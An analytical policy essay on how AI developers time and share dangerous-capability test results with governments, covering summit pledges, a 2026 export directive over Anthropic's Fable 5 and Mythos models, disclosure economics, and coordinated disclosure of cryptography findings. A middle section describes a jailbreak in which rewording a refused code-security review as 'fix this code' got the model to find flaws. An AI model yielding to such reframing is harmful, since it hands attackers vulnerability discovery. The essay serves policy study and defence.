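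The developers' firmest promise is to have fail-safe mechanisms that can stop a model's operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. This covers unreleased models like the one that broke into Hugging Face, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. It does not cover copies that other people have downloaded, and several of the signers publish their models' weights. The developers only "acknowledge" the risk that someone could remove the safeguards from such models.

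The language on outside testing is weaker, with developers supporting independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already allows some outside testing could probably comply without changing anything. Governments and companies also agreed to publish the findings of their evaluations in a standard format, leaving out sensitive results, and to build a shared public repository. They recognised the value of aligning their incident reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation on incidents would help.

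CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call is too weak, according to Stanciuc. It sets no deadlines and no shared limits on risk. The signers commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this commitment adds little where no such standards exist.

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only US-based frontier developers that signed both the accord and the Call. Google, Meta and xAI promised Washington internal controls but did not join the Paris promise on shutdown. The Seoul commitments remain easier to check than either 2026 text because they required a public document by a known date. Neither 2026 text gives outsiders anything definite to look for when leaders meet in Geneva.

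### How the International AI Safety Report gets written

Governments at Bletchley also asked for a shared account of the evidence, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. An interim version appeared days before the Seoul summit in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 before Paris, and the second in February 2026 before New Delhi.

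The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), had more than 30 writers, mostly from universities and research institutes. UK AISI and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provided the secretariat. Planning ran from February to July 2025, and the whole project took about a year.

Outside specialists reviewed early drafts of the chapters. A combined draft then went to senior scientific advisers, representatives of companies and civil society, and a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The panel's list of countries includes China and Switzerland but not the United States, although most of the leading developers are American.

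Eighteen companies reviewed the draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI or any Chinese developer. A reviewer could point out that the draft misdescribed its model or missed a study, but the writers had full discretion over the content and took up comments "where appropriate". The report makes no policy recommendations, so companies have less to lobby for.

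Companies probably have more influence through what they publish beforehand. The report summarises existing research, some of which only developers can produce. The 2026 edition cites developers' security analyses as evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. It also notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help for novices developing biological weapons. A result that a company shared only in a classified meeting would be hard to use in a public report like this.

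Every edition also needs a cut-off date. For the first, it was 5 December 2024, about eight weeks before publication. In between, OpenAI announced strong results for its o3 model, and Bengio had to add a note about them at the front. An annual report ages quickly in any case. The 2026 edition says that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A minister who took the previous year's edition to New Delhi would have had a figure about a third of the current one.

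Bengio's team responded by issuing shorter "key updates" between editions. One in October 2025 covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and another in November covered safeguards and risk management. These updates give a company a second chance to get a finding into the shared evidence, which reduces the pressure to rush out a half-finished result before a summit.

### Lunch at Évian

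Seven company leaders joined the heads of government at the G7 lunch in Évian on 17 June 2026: Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Alexandr Wang of Meta, Arthur Mensch of Mistral, Aidan Gomez of Cohere and Marc Benioff of Salesforce. Trump brought his secretaries of state, commerce and the Treasury, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*.

Most of the public information about the discussion comes from OpenAI. The company's Chris Lehane told reporters that governments and companies had talked about a US-led forum where democratic countries could work on AI safety standards. They also discussed children's online safety and keeping the technology available around the world. The other companies did not immediately respond to Axios, and Trump said only that the meeting was "excellent" and that AI needed care.

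Lehane's account may well be accurate, but OpenAI had an interest in the idea it described. Lehane said common standards could help ensure "continued access to the frontier models". That access would have appealed to the other leaders because Washington had just put export controls on Anthropic's latest models. Amodei was eating with Howard Lutnick, whose department had imposed the controls. Trump had also signed Executive Order 14409 15 days earlier. Nobody could have planned that agenda when France chose the summit date.

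The best-documented contact before the lunch is Altman's lobbying trip to Washington in early June. The proposals he promoted there resemble what Lehane described afterwards, but the accounts of the trip contain no link to Évian and no mention of a paper or test result that a company gave the leaders in advance. Officials and companies may have prepared carefully for the lunch, or very little.

### Mythos and the Beijing meeting

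Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026 shows how a company can affect leaders' talks without taking part in them. In April, Anthropic had refused to give the Chinese government access to a new model it considered too risky to release, according to a New York Times report cited by Semafor. The timing and description fit Mythos Preview. Semafor took the refusal as a sign that rivalry between the two countries could endanger their talks on AI safety.

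Mythos may have pushed AI up the agenda, since both governments were worried about models that find and exploit software flaws, but the evidence is circumstantial. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says observers already expected technology to be a top priority because of the dispute over advanced chips as well as AI.

The leaders then said little about either. Trump's comments afterwards indicated that they had hardly discussed AI beyond cooperation on shared safety standards, and neither government's official summary mentioned it. China announced a dialogue on AI between the two countries without giving a date. The United States had not announced one when CSIS wrote.

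A company that gets a seat on a leader's delegation may still not have its issue discussed. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, joined the president's delegation at the last minute, while the sale of the company's H200 chips to China was in dispute. The US trade representative said afterwards that the two sides had not discussed export controls on chips.

American officials had at least heard from the developers before the trip, in the classified sessions for House staff in April and in the briefing OpenAI said it gave the White House that week. The published accounts of these sessions do not mention the coming summit or show whether any test result reached the people who prepared Trump for it. They also do not show whether, before Beijing heard Anthropic's refusal, the company had explained it to Washington.

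### Working back from Geneva

A company that wants to contribute to the Geneva AI Summit should have started by December 2026. The calendar below works backwards from the summit. Some of the inferred dates assume that Bengio's team will write a third edition for Geneva on the same schedule as the first, which had its cut-off 67 days before the Paris summit and was published 12 days before it.

| Date | What happens | Status |
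|---|---|---|
| 21 and 22 June 2027 | Leaders, companies and researchers meet in Geneva | Known |
| Mid-June | Companies and hosts agree the last changes to any joint promise | Inferred from the late edits to the Paris Call |
| About 9 June | The next *International AI Safety Report* appears | Inferred |
| Early June | Staff brief the chief executive on the newest checkpoint and the latest news | Inferred from Évian |
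| May | The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets in New York | Known |
| About 15 April | The report's writers stop adding evidence | Inferred |
| February and March | Companies publish their results and comment on the draft report | Inferred |
| January | Testers finish the main experiments, and lawyers and policy staff start their review | Inferred |
| Until June | Companies give their views in the "Road to Geneva" consultations | Series known, best timing inferred |

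The weak point of this plan is the long gap between January and June. A developer could release a new model in that time, and its chief executive would be presenting results for an old one. Repeating a few of the same tests on the newest checkpoint in May would show leaders the direction of change, even if nobody had time for a full study.

On this calendar, the testers who make the water utility finding in March 2027 would have about a month to confirm and publish it before the likely cut-off, and publishing the details could help attackers. The finding would probably reach Geneva as a sentence in a speech or a remark over lunch. The governments that needed to act on it should have heard about it long before, through a briefing or their own tests.

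Companies could use a later meeting as the deadline for a promise that needs more time. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the 2027 G20, the group of the largest economies, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Companies could agree in Geneva on what they will measure and report the first results at the G20, much as the Seoul signers had until Paris to publish their frameworks.

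## Readiness: when a research result is fit for government review

The testers who made the water utility finding may still not know whether it is right when the cut-off for Geneva arrives. A research result is ready when it is reliable, explained and cleared enough for officials to act on it. What counts as enough depends on the action, because a result can justify another week of testing long before it justifies stopping a release.

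### Four tests of a result

A result is fully ready for government review if it is reliable, it applies to the model the company will release, officials can interpret it, and the company is allowed to share it with them. The utility finding could easily meet some of these conditions but not others.

Suppose the checkpoint broke into a practice copy of the utility's control system in 12 of 40 attempts. That is a 30 per cent success rate, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be from about 18 to 45 per cent. Even this range assumes that the attempts were independent, which they were not in UK AISI's July test. To check reliability, a second team could rebuild the practice network and repeat the test, while someone reads the transcripts to make sure the model did not just exploit a mistake in the set-up. If the second team gets 11 out of 40, the result is reliable.

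The 30 per cent figure may still not apply to the released model. The checkpoint comes from the middle of training, and further training will probably make the model more skilled but also teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The company will then add filters. So the figure may be too low for a thief who steals the finished weights and far too high for an ordinary customer. Officials presumably had this problem in mind when they asked, in the August framework, for models close to release.

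Officials need comparisons to interpret a result. An official who reads about a 30 per cent success rate needs to know how often a skilled person would succeed in the same time, whether a model that anyone can download would do as well, and whether real utilities have better defences than the practice one used in the test. Testers often know the answers but leave them out because they seem obvious.

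What a company can share depends on the recipient. If the practice network copies a real product with an unpatched flaw, the company can describe the flaw to CISA but not to a summit audience, and lawyers may need to check the company's obligations to the manufacturer. The company might take a day to clear a one-page warning and a month to clear the full transcripts.

In this example, the finding is reliable and can be shared with a few people, but it doesn't yet apply to the release and can be interpreted only if the testers ran the comparisons. CISA could already ask the manufacturer to fix the flaw, since it exists whichever version of the model the AI company eventually sells. Before anyone decided to delay the release, the test would need to be repeated on a version much closer to the final model.

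### The evidence dilemma

Officials often have to choose between an early result and a ready one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Officials who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

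The report describes the choice officials face, but a developer faces a version of it earlier, when it decides whether they will hear about a result at all. The case for making them wait has five premises:

1. Early results are often wrong, or stop being true as training continues.
2. Officials who hear an alarming result will act on it, whatever the caveats.
3. Some of those actions do damage and are hard to reverse.
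4. After a false alarm, officials will take the next warning less seriously.
5. Better evidence will arrive before the harm does.

A developer is least able to vouch for the fifth premise, because it may know when its own tests will finish but not when a rival will release a similar model or when a hostile group will find the same flaw. Whether the second premise holds depends on who hears the result. CAISI's testers know how often a first result changes, but a cabinet secretary who hears it by telephone may not.

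One reason to brief governments early is that defenders need time to act. A utility may take weeks to repair its systems, so a warning delayed until there is full proof can come too late to help. The case for early briefing also assumes that proof takes a long time compared with the life of a model. It further assumes that officials can take steps that waste little effort if the finding turns out to be false, such as assigning testers, arranging security clearances or asking for access to the checkpoint. Another reason is that officials may otherwise hear about the result from someone who knows less about it.

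Supporters of early briefing have to assume that officials will take only steps that require little money or effort until the evidence improves, while supporters of waiting assume that officials will go further before then. Their main disagreement is about how particular officials behave, which experience could settle.

### What a preliminary briefing is worth

The outcome of a briefing depends heavily on how officials respond, as an invented example shows. A finding has a 60 per cent chance of being true. Acting on it brings a benefit of 100 if it is true and causes a harm of 80 if it is false. If officials wait until they are certain, they avoid the false alarm but lose 30 per cent of the benefit to delay. If the company instead gives a briefing marked preliminary, and officials at first take only steps that require little effort, they keep a benefit of 90 and limit the harm from a false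 alarm to 10.

| Choice | If true (60%) | If false (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 100 | −80 | 60 − 32 = 28 |
| Wait for certainty | 70 | 0 | 42 |
| Preliminary briefing | 90 | −10 | 54 − 4 = 50 |

The preliminary briefing has the highest value, but only if officials treat it as preliminary. If they treat it as final, a false alarm again subtracts 80 instead of 10. If the probability of this is *t*, the briefing is worth 50 − 28*t*, which is less than the 42 from waiting once *t* exceeds about 29 per cent. A company should therefore wait if it expects officials to treat the briefing as final one time in three, but should brief them if it expects this one time in five.

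The best choice also depends on how likely the finding is to be true and how much benefit is lost by waiting. If officials respect the label, the preliminary briefing is best when the finding has between about a 33 and 88 per cent chance of being true. Below that range it is better to wait, and above it officials should act at once. If waiting reduced the benefit by less than about 17 per cent, instead of 30, it would be better than even a well-handled preliminary briefing, so a team that can finish its checks in a few days should usually do so before briefing officials.

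A company can make overreaction less likely by stating at the top of the document which decisions the evidence does not yet support, giving the date of the next result, and taking the finding first to people who can test it. Similarly, a company filing an EU interim incident report can record the cause as not yet known.

### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026 American officials heard about a research result on a Thursday and forced two models off the market on the Friday.

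On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model, Fable 5 for general use and the less restricted Mythos 5 for partners in Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 and found a jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with the White House on an unrelated subject. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models were a concern.

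At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without explaining it. The formal order, which came at 5:21 p.m., barred Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national, even one living in the United States or working for the company. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

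#### What officials had in hand

The evidence was Amazon's report and phone conversations about it. That evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the order contained no specific details and that the government had offered the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed the report, gives the fullest public description of it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code", and they then turned its output by hand into scripts for testing the repairs. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that the model has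 to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses.

#### What Anthropic and outside experts disputed

Anthropic accepted that the technique worked but denied that it gave an attacker anything new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

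Nearly 150 security leaders agreed, signing an open letter against the controls organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. They argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely so, and that the order took a valuable tool away from defenders. This is weaker confirmation than it might seem from the number of signatures, because Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, and Anthropic had chosen Moussouris. Stamos had at least spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute.

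Officials made a different comparison. One told Axios that the administration did not consider other models a threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This view has a reasonable argument behind it, since a gap in a stronger model's safeguards matters more. The next request through the same gap might produce something no other model can. But Amazon's report didn't show that this would happen. According to Kahn, the technique did not unlock Mythos's most worrying ability, which is to combine several flaws into a complete attack without human help. Someone needed to try the technique on harder tasks to find out, and the published accounts of those two days do not mention anyone in government doing so.

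The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic responded. Trump's adviser David Sacks said that officials acted reluctantly after Dario Amodei refused their request (Fortune, 2026). In Axios's *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem. Anthropic also said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Officials replied that the company had failed to honour the new executive order, although that order was voluntary and ten days old. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* reports that Amodei told officials the problem was narrow and nobody had achieved a full jailbreak. Officials who wanted the model withdrawn by that afternoon may well have heard this as a refusal.

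Amazon's report may not have been the main reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had shown the government a list of 111 organisations due to receive Mythos, and later disclosed that about 50 more had been added. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut off its access when asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* treats Amazon's finding as the last straw, but notes that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the Post. If the account is right, some officials wanted controls anyway, and better evidence about the jailbreak might not have changed their minds.

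#### How it ended

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Moussouris had rightly predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders, but the prediction that nobody could meaningfully fix it was too strong. Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards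 that the government had treated as inadequate in mid-June. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that outsiders still could not tell what had satisfied the Commerce Department, especially about foreign access.

#### The directive against the four tests

Amazon's result was reliable in the narrow sense that the technique worked and Anthropic reproduced the relevant behaviour. It applied directly to Fable 5 because the researchers had tested the product on sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design and went only to vetted organisations whose users were allowed to do security work, so a way around Fable's filters showed little about Mythos 5 and was a poor reason to restrict it.

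The main problem was interpretation. Officials could not tell how much the result mattered without running the same prompts on other models, which CAISI could probably have done in a day or two. The result was also shared badly. A cabinet member heard about it by telephone without the developer's reply, and the developer then had to answer an accusation it had not seen in writing. Officials treated a preliminary result as final, the mistake that makes early briefing worse than waiting in the invented example. Because of this, most users went 18 days without either model, including the defenders who had been using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws.

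Anthropic's own first account was not fully ready either. On 12 June, the company described a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, previously known flaws. It did not mention until 30 June that the model had also written code to exploit one of them. Other models could do this too, but an official who heard about the exploit code from Amazon and then read Anthropic's first statement would have had some reason to distrust the company.

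Anthropic concluded that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that scores a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would get a mixed score. It added almost nothing to existing tools, but a three-word request is very easy to discover, and only the later manual steps made it harder to use. If officials added up the four scores, a harmless trick that everyone knows could look moderately serious. The other criteria should therefore count only if the gain over existing tools is substantial.

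### Did the NSA exercise play a part?

On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner argued at a committee hearing for mandatory tests before release, saying that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the statement to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. The Economist quoted it, and about a week later social media users turned it into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

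Other accounts are less dramatic. An unnamed official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model together through Project Glasswing, and that it had identified weaknesses in highly secure systems within hours but had not necessarily exploited them in that time (Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). A US official told Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, that Warner had misunderstood Rudd and that the work was a security exercise on internal networks (Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). The NSA declined to comment.

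Joshi warned against reading the quotation literally and wrote that the result "surely depends" on using other tools under particular conditions. This was a sensible guess, but Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached 'almost all' NSA classified systems*, presented it as an established fact about the exercise. The public version of the story had left out one caveat and then included another that nobody had confirmed. Officials who get a finding third-hand face the same problem.

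Tom's Hardware also dated the exercise to 11 June, the day before the order, and suggested that the exercise was the missing explanation for it. The date is very probably wrong, because 11 June is when Warner described results that Rudd had already passed on. The NSA was using an earlier model, Mythos Preview, by April, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so the exercise could have taken place at any time in the two months before the hearing. It may have involved that model instead of either of the two that the order covered.

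Some indirect evidence still links the exercise to the 12 June order. The Post reported that the NSA wanted controls before Fable's release. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, so that it could make sure national security systems were strong enough. People who had just watched a model find holes in classified networks would have good reason to think this way. But the reasons officials gave at the time were the jailbreak and foreign access. The exercise probably influenced what the NSA thought of Mythos in general, but the evidence that it prompted the order is weak.

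Even an accurate account of the exercise would have been a poor guide to Fable 5, because the exercise concerned what a Mythos model could do for authorised testers, not what the public could get past Fable's filters. The order also interrupted this kind of testing. According to Defense One, the NSA's testing teams lost access to Mythos because their permission to use it came through Project Glasswing.

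### When "not ready" is an excuse

Officials in June acted on too little evidence. But a company can also abuse the need for more evidence by claiming that an unwelcome result is not ready. Outsiders can't tell whether the company is still checking its work or has finished and dislikes the answer.

The accounting scholar Ronald Dye analysed a similar situation in 1985. In his model, as *Damages and Materiality* (2024) summarises it, the seller of an asset may or may not have private information about its value, and decides whether to tell potential buyers what they know. Because buyers know that the seller may have nothing to tell, a seller with bad news can stay silent without being distinguishable from one with no news.

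The model applies to test results under a few assumptions. The quality of a result ranges from 0, the worst for the company, to 1, the most reassuring, with every value equally likely. The company has a result with probability *q*, and if it has one, it can either show it truthfully or say that nothing is ready. Officials know *q* but not whether the company has a result, and they assume a silent company's quality is the average for all companies that would stay silent.

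A company with a result better than that average gains by showing it, and a company with a worse one gains by hiding it. The cutoff *c* between the two must therefore equal the value that officials place on silence, a condition that *The Kind of Silence* (2022) derives for financial markets. With uniform quality, it becomes:

*c* = [(1 − *q*) × ½ + *qc* × *c*/2] ÷ [(1 − *q*) + *qc*]

The denominator is the share of companies that stay silent. Those with no result have an average quality of ½, and those hiding a result below the cutoff have an average of *c*/2. Solving for the cutoff gives *c* = √(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 + √(1 − *q*)).

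| Chance that the company holds a result | Results it hides | Silences that conceal a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | The worst 41% | 29% |
| 90% | The worst 24% | 68% |
| 99% | The worst 9% | 90% |

When officials think there is only an even chance that a company has a result, most companies that stay silent have nothing to report, so hiding a bad result is fairly safe. Silence looks much worse when officials are 90 per cent sure a result exists, so a company with a mediocre result does better to show it. Companies then hide only the really bad results, which are the ones officials most need to see.

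The model works only if silence has consequences for the company. Officials might respond to silence by testing an AI system for longer or asking for a narrower release. If they draw no conclusion from silence, the company can hide every result it dislikes. A company may also want to hide results that make its AI system look less dangerous. For example, a developer that sells security tools may be happy to show that its system is good at hacking, and would then hide unimpressive results.

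Companies may have other reasons for staying quiet. *The Kind of Silence* also considers a company that selectively hides results only some of the time, and officials should interpret such a company's silence more favorably. If *q* is one half and the company is selective half the time, the value of its silence in the same calculation is about 0.45 instead of 0.41. A company with a reputation for openness therefore loses slightly less when it does hide a result.

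*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves, for a broad class of such models, that companies disclose less as the obstacles to disclosure grow. When the size of those obstacles is already very uncertain, more uncertainty reduces disclosure further. The June directive probably had this effect on AI companies, which saw one report lead to an 18-day shutdown that nobody had predicted. Since then, some companies may have stayed silent because they feared the reaction rather than because they had a bad result.

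Officials with little technical help might receive more results from companies but learn less from each. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) found that in a version of Dye's disclosure model, companies disclose more often as readers' interpretations become noisier. This is probably because readers who cannot measure a weak result exactly will judge it to be somewhat better than it is.

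Theorists disagree about whether fining companies for concealment would increase disclosure. In 2017 Dye concluded that, paradoxically, higher damages for non-disclosure can reduce disclosure, because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller stays silent. In the model in *Damages and Materiality*, higher damages can instead make a firm switch earlier to full disclosure. Officials don't buy anything from a silent company and would not receive damages, so Dye's paradox may not apply to them. A fine also requires someone to prove that the company had the result.

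### Registering tests when they begin

Registration would help with that proof. Before starting a planned test of a dangerous ability, a developer could file a short confidential entry with CAISI or UK AISI. The entry would list the ability, model version, method, number of attempts and expected finishing date. For much the same reason, medical researchers register clinical trials before enrolling patients.

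An official could then tell whether a company is silent because it has no result yet or because it is hiding one. While the test is running, the company has nothing to hide, so an honest developer avoids the suspicion that falls on every silent company in Dye's model. In that model, when the probability *q* that a company has a result is 90 per cent, officials value silence at 0.24, although companies that really have no result average 0.5. Once the test has finished, officials know that a result exists, so *q* approaches 100 per cent and the share of results worth hiding approaches zero.

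A company could still say that its result was not ready, but it would have to explain why. It might need to repeat the test, run it on a later checkpoint, add a comparison or wait for legal review. Officials could judge roughly how long each of these should take, so they might accept a two-week legal review but ask harder questions if it lasted more than three months.

Developers could get around a registry by trying a test informally and registering it only if the model did well. Much useful work also begins with a researcher typing questions into a new model, without planning to register a test. Occasional checks of the company's computing logs against the registry would catch some unregistered tests, though not all. A company might also register so many minor tests that officials could not follow them. The entries would also show which abilities a developer was worried about. Rivals and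 attackers would like to know this, so the registry would need good security.

Registration would not have prevented the mistakes of June 2026, when an investor found the result and haste, not concealment, caused the trouble. It would be more useful for tests that developers run on their own unreleased models. A voluntary registry would probably attract the companies with the least to hide. To attract others, the government could offer an incentive, such as the early answer companies already want on whether a model counts as covered under Executive Order 14409.

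## Dangerous findings: whom to tell, and when

A company may have good reason to keep even a finished result from the public. Suppose the testers in the earlier example confirm that their model can break into a water utility. If they publish the transcripts, attackers can copy the method, but if they tell nobody, the utilities won't know what to fix. Security researchers have dealt with this problem for decades through coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a weakness before telling the public, on an agreed timetable.

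### Coordinated disclosure in software

In the 1990s, a researcher who found a flaw in a program could report it privately to the maker, who often ignored it, or post everything on a public mailing list such as Bugtraq. A public post forced the maker to act but also armed attackers before a repair existed. Coordinated disclosure developed as a compromise, and it usually goes like this:

1. The finder privately reports the flaw to whoever maintains the software, with enough detail to reproduce it.
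2. The maintainer confirms the flaw, judges how serious it is and agrees a publication date with the finder.
3. The maintainer writes and tests a repair, called a patch.
4. The maintainer releases the patch together with a public notice.
5. The finder publishes the technical details, sometimes a few weeks later so that users have time to install the patch.

The deadline gives the maintainer a reason to hurry. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between people who find flaws and software makers, normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, even if no patch exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, plus 30 more for users to install a patch that arrives on time. It allows only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

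The process gets harder when the same flaw affects many companies' products. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a weakness in the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Software makers secretly worked on patches for months, released them together on 8 July, and hoped to keep the details quiet until a conference in August. Within two weeks of the release, another researcher guessed the flaw and published the guess.

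### Why AI findings fit badly

When a model finds a bug in a particular program, testers can report it in the usual way, but that process doesn't work for the model's skill at finding bugs. The developer can add filters or limit who uses the model, but neither step affects a rival's model or one whose weights are public. Everyone who runs vulnerable software needs the warning, and that is far too many people to tell in confidence.

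A 90-day deadline is of little use for a weakness in the mathematics behind encryption, because no single organization can repair it and the repair takes years. NIST can publish a replacement standard, but every bank, browser maker and phone company then has to install it, and some equipment cannot take updates at all. President Trump ordered federal agencies in June 2026 to speed up their move to new encryption, and the White House budget director set out how they should do it in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026). Even so, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the most important federal systems have until 2030 to replace the encryption that protects their keys, until 2031 to replace their digital signatures, and until 2035 for everything else. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) instead gives 2030 for the whole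 transition.

New encryption also protects only what people send after they install it. The NSA warned in December that adversaries are already recording encrypted traffic to read once they can decrypt it.

### Mythos Preview, spring 2026

The public first heard of Anthropic's Mythos model by accident. On 26 March 2026, Fortune reported on a draft announcement that Anthropic had left in an unsecured, searchable file store. The draft warned of serious cybersecurity risks.

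According to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*, Anthropic said it had briefed senior officials across the US government on the model's full offensive and defensive abilities before any outside release. The article doesn't date the first briefing, which may have come before or after the leak. About a week before the launch, Vice-President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and two security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The call therefore included Anthropic's main rivals before its customers had the model. Two anonymous sources told CNBC that the participants discussed how to respond if such models came to favour attackers.

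Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on 7 April, but only for members of Project Glasswing, which included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with 40 other organisations responsible for critical software. On the same day Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of the largest American banks to warn them about the model. The government asked banks with access to Mythos to search for vulnerabilities with it. Germany's federal cybersecurity office was also examining the model, and its president, Claudia Plattner, expected "upheavals" in how people deal with security flaws.

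Anthropic's Dario Amodei met chief of staff Susie Wiles and Bessent at the White House on 17 April. By then the Treasury and other agencies wanted access to Mythos too, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*. The government was still fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label, but both sides tried to keep that dispute out of the talks. One US official, speaking to Axios, suspected Anthropic of using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government".

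The suspicion is difficult to test, because an honest warning about a powerful tool also advertises it. The order in which people heard fits coordinated disclosure, since the first users included the companies whose software most needed repair. But Anthropic chose those users itself, and a small software project it left out got a warning without the means to act on it. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public nine weeks later. OpenAI had offered vetted defenders its own cyber model within weeks of the Mythos launch, so the restriction could not have gained much more time than that.

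### Two separate findings about encryption

Most internet traffic depends on public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message or check a signature but only the holder of a secret key can read or sign. It is secure only while certain mathematical problems remain too hard to solve. A large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, would break the main methods in use today, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. NIST has therefore published "post-quantum" standards. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

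In late 2026 AI companies had two kinds of bad news about cryptography. Anthropic had a theoretical result about lattices, which concerned the new standards, and it published this result in full. Anthropic and OpenAI had also separately found weaknesses in some of the older methods that the new standards are meant to replace. Neither company has published those weaknesses.

The government had known for some time that something of the second kind was coming. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in private talks going back to the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

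### 30 November to 6 December 2026

By the last weekend of November, rumours that AI had broken encryption were all over the internet. That Sunday, Otto's *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (2026) reported that cryptographers had responded by forming the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Its 21 members advise researchers on how to disclose an advance and reach the people it affects, according to GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026).

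On Monday 30 November Anthropic published its lattice papers. Several CIRG members had received the results on 16 November, so the group could publish an assessment the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the new attack would need a quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. The result matters because it suggests that larger versions of lattice-based standards would gain security more slowly than experts had believed. CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, choosing the highest security level an application can support, and combining methods based on different mathematics.

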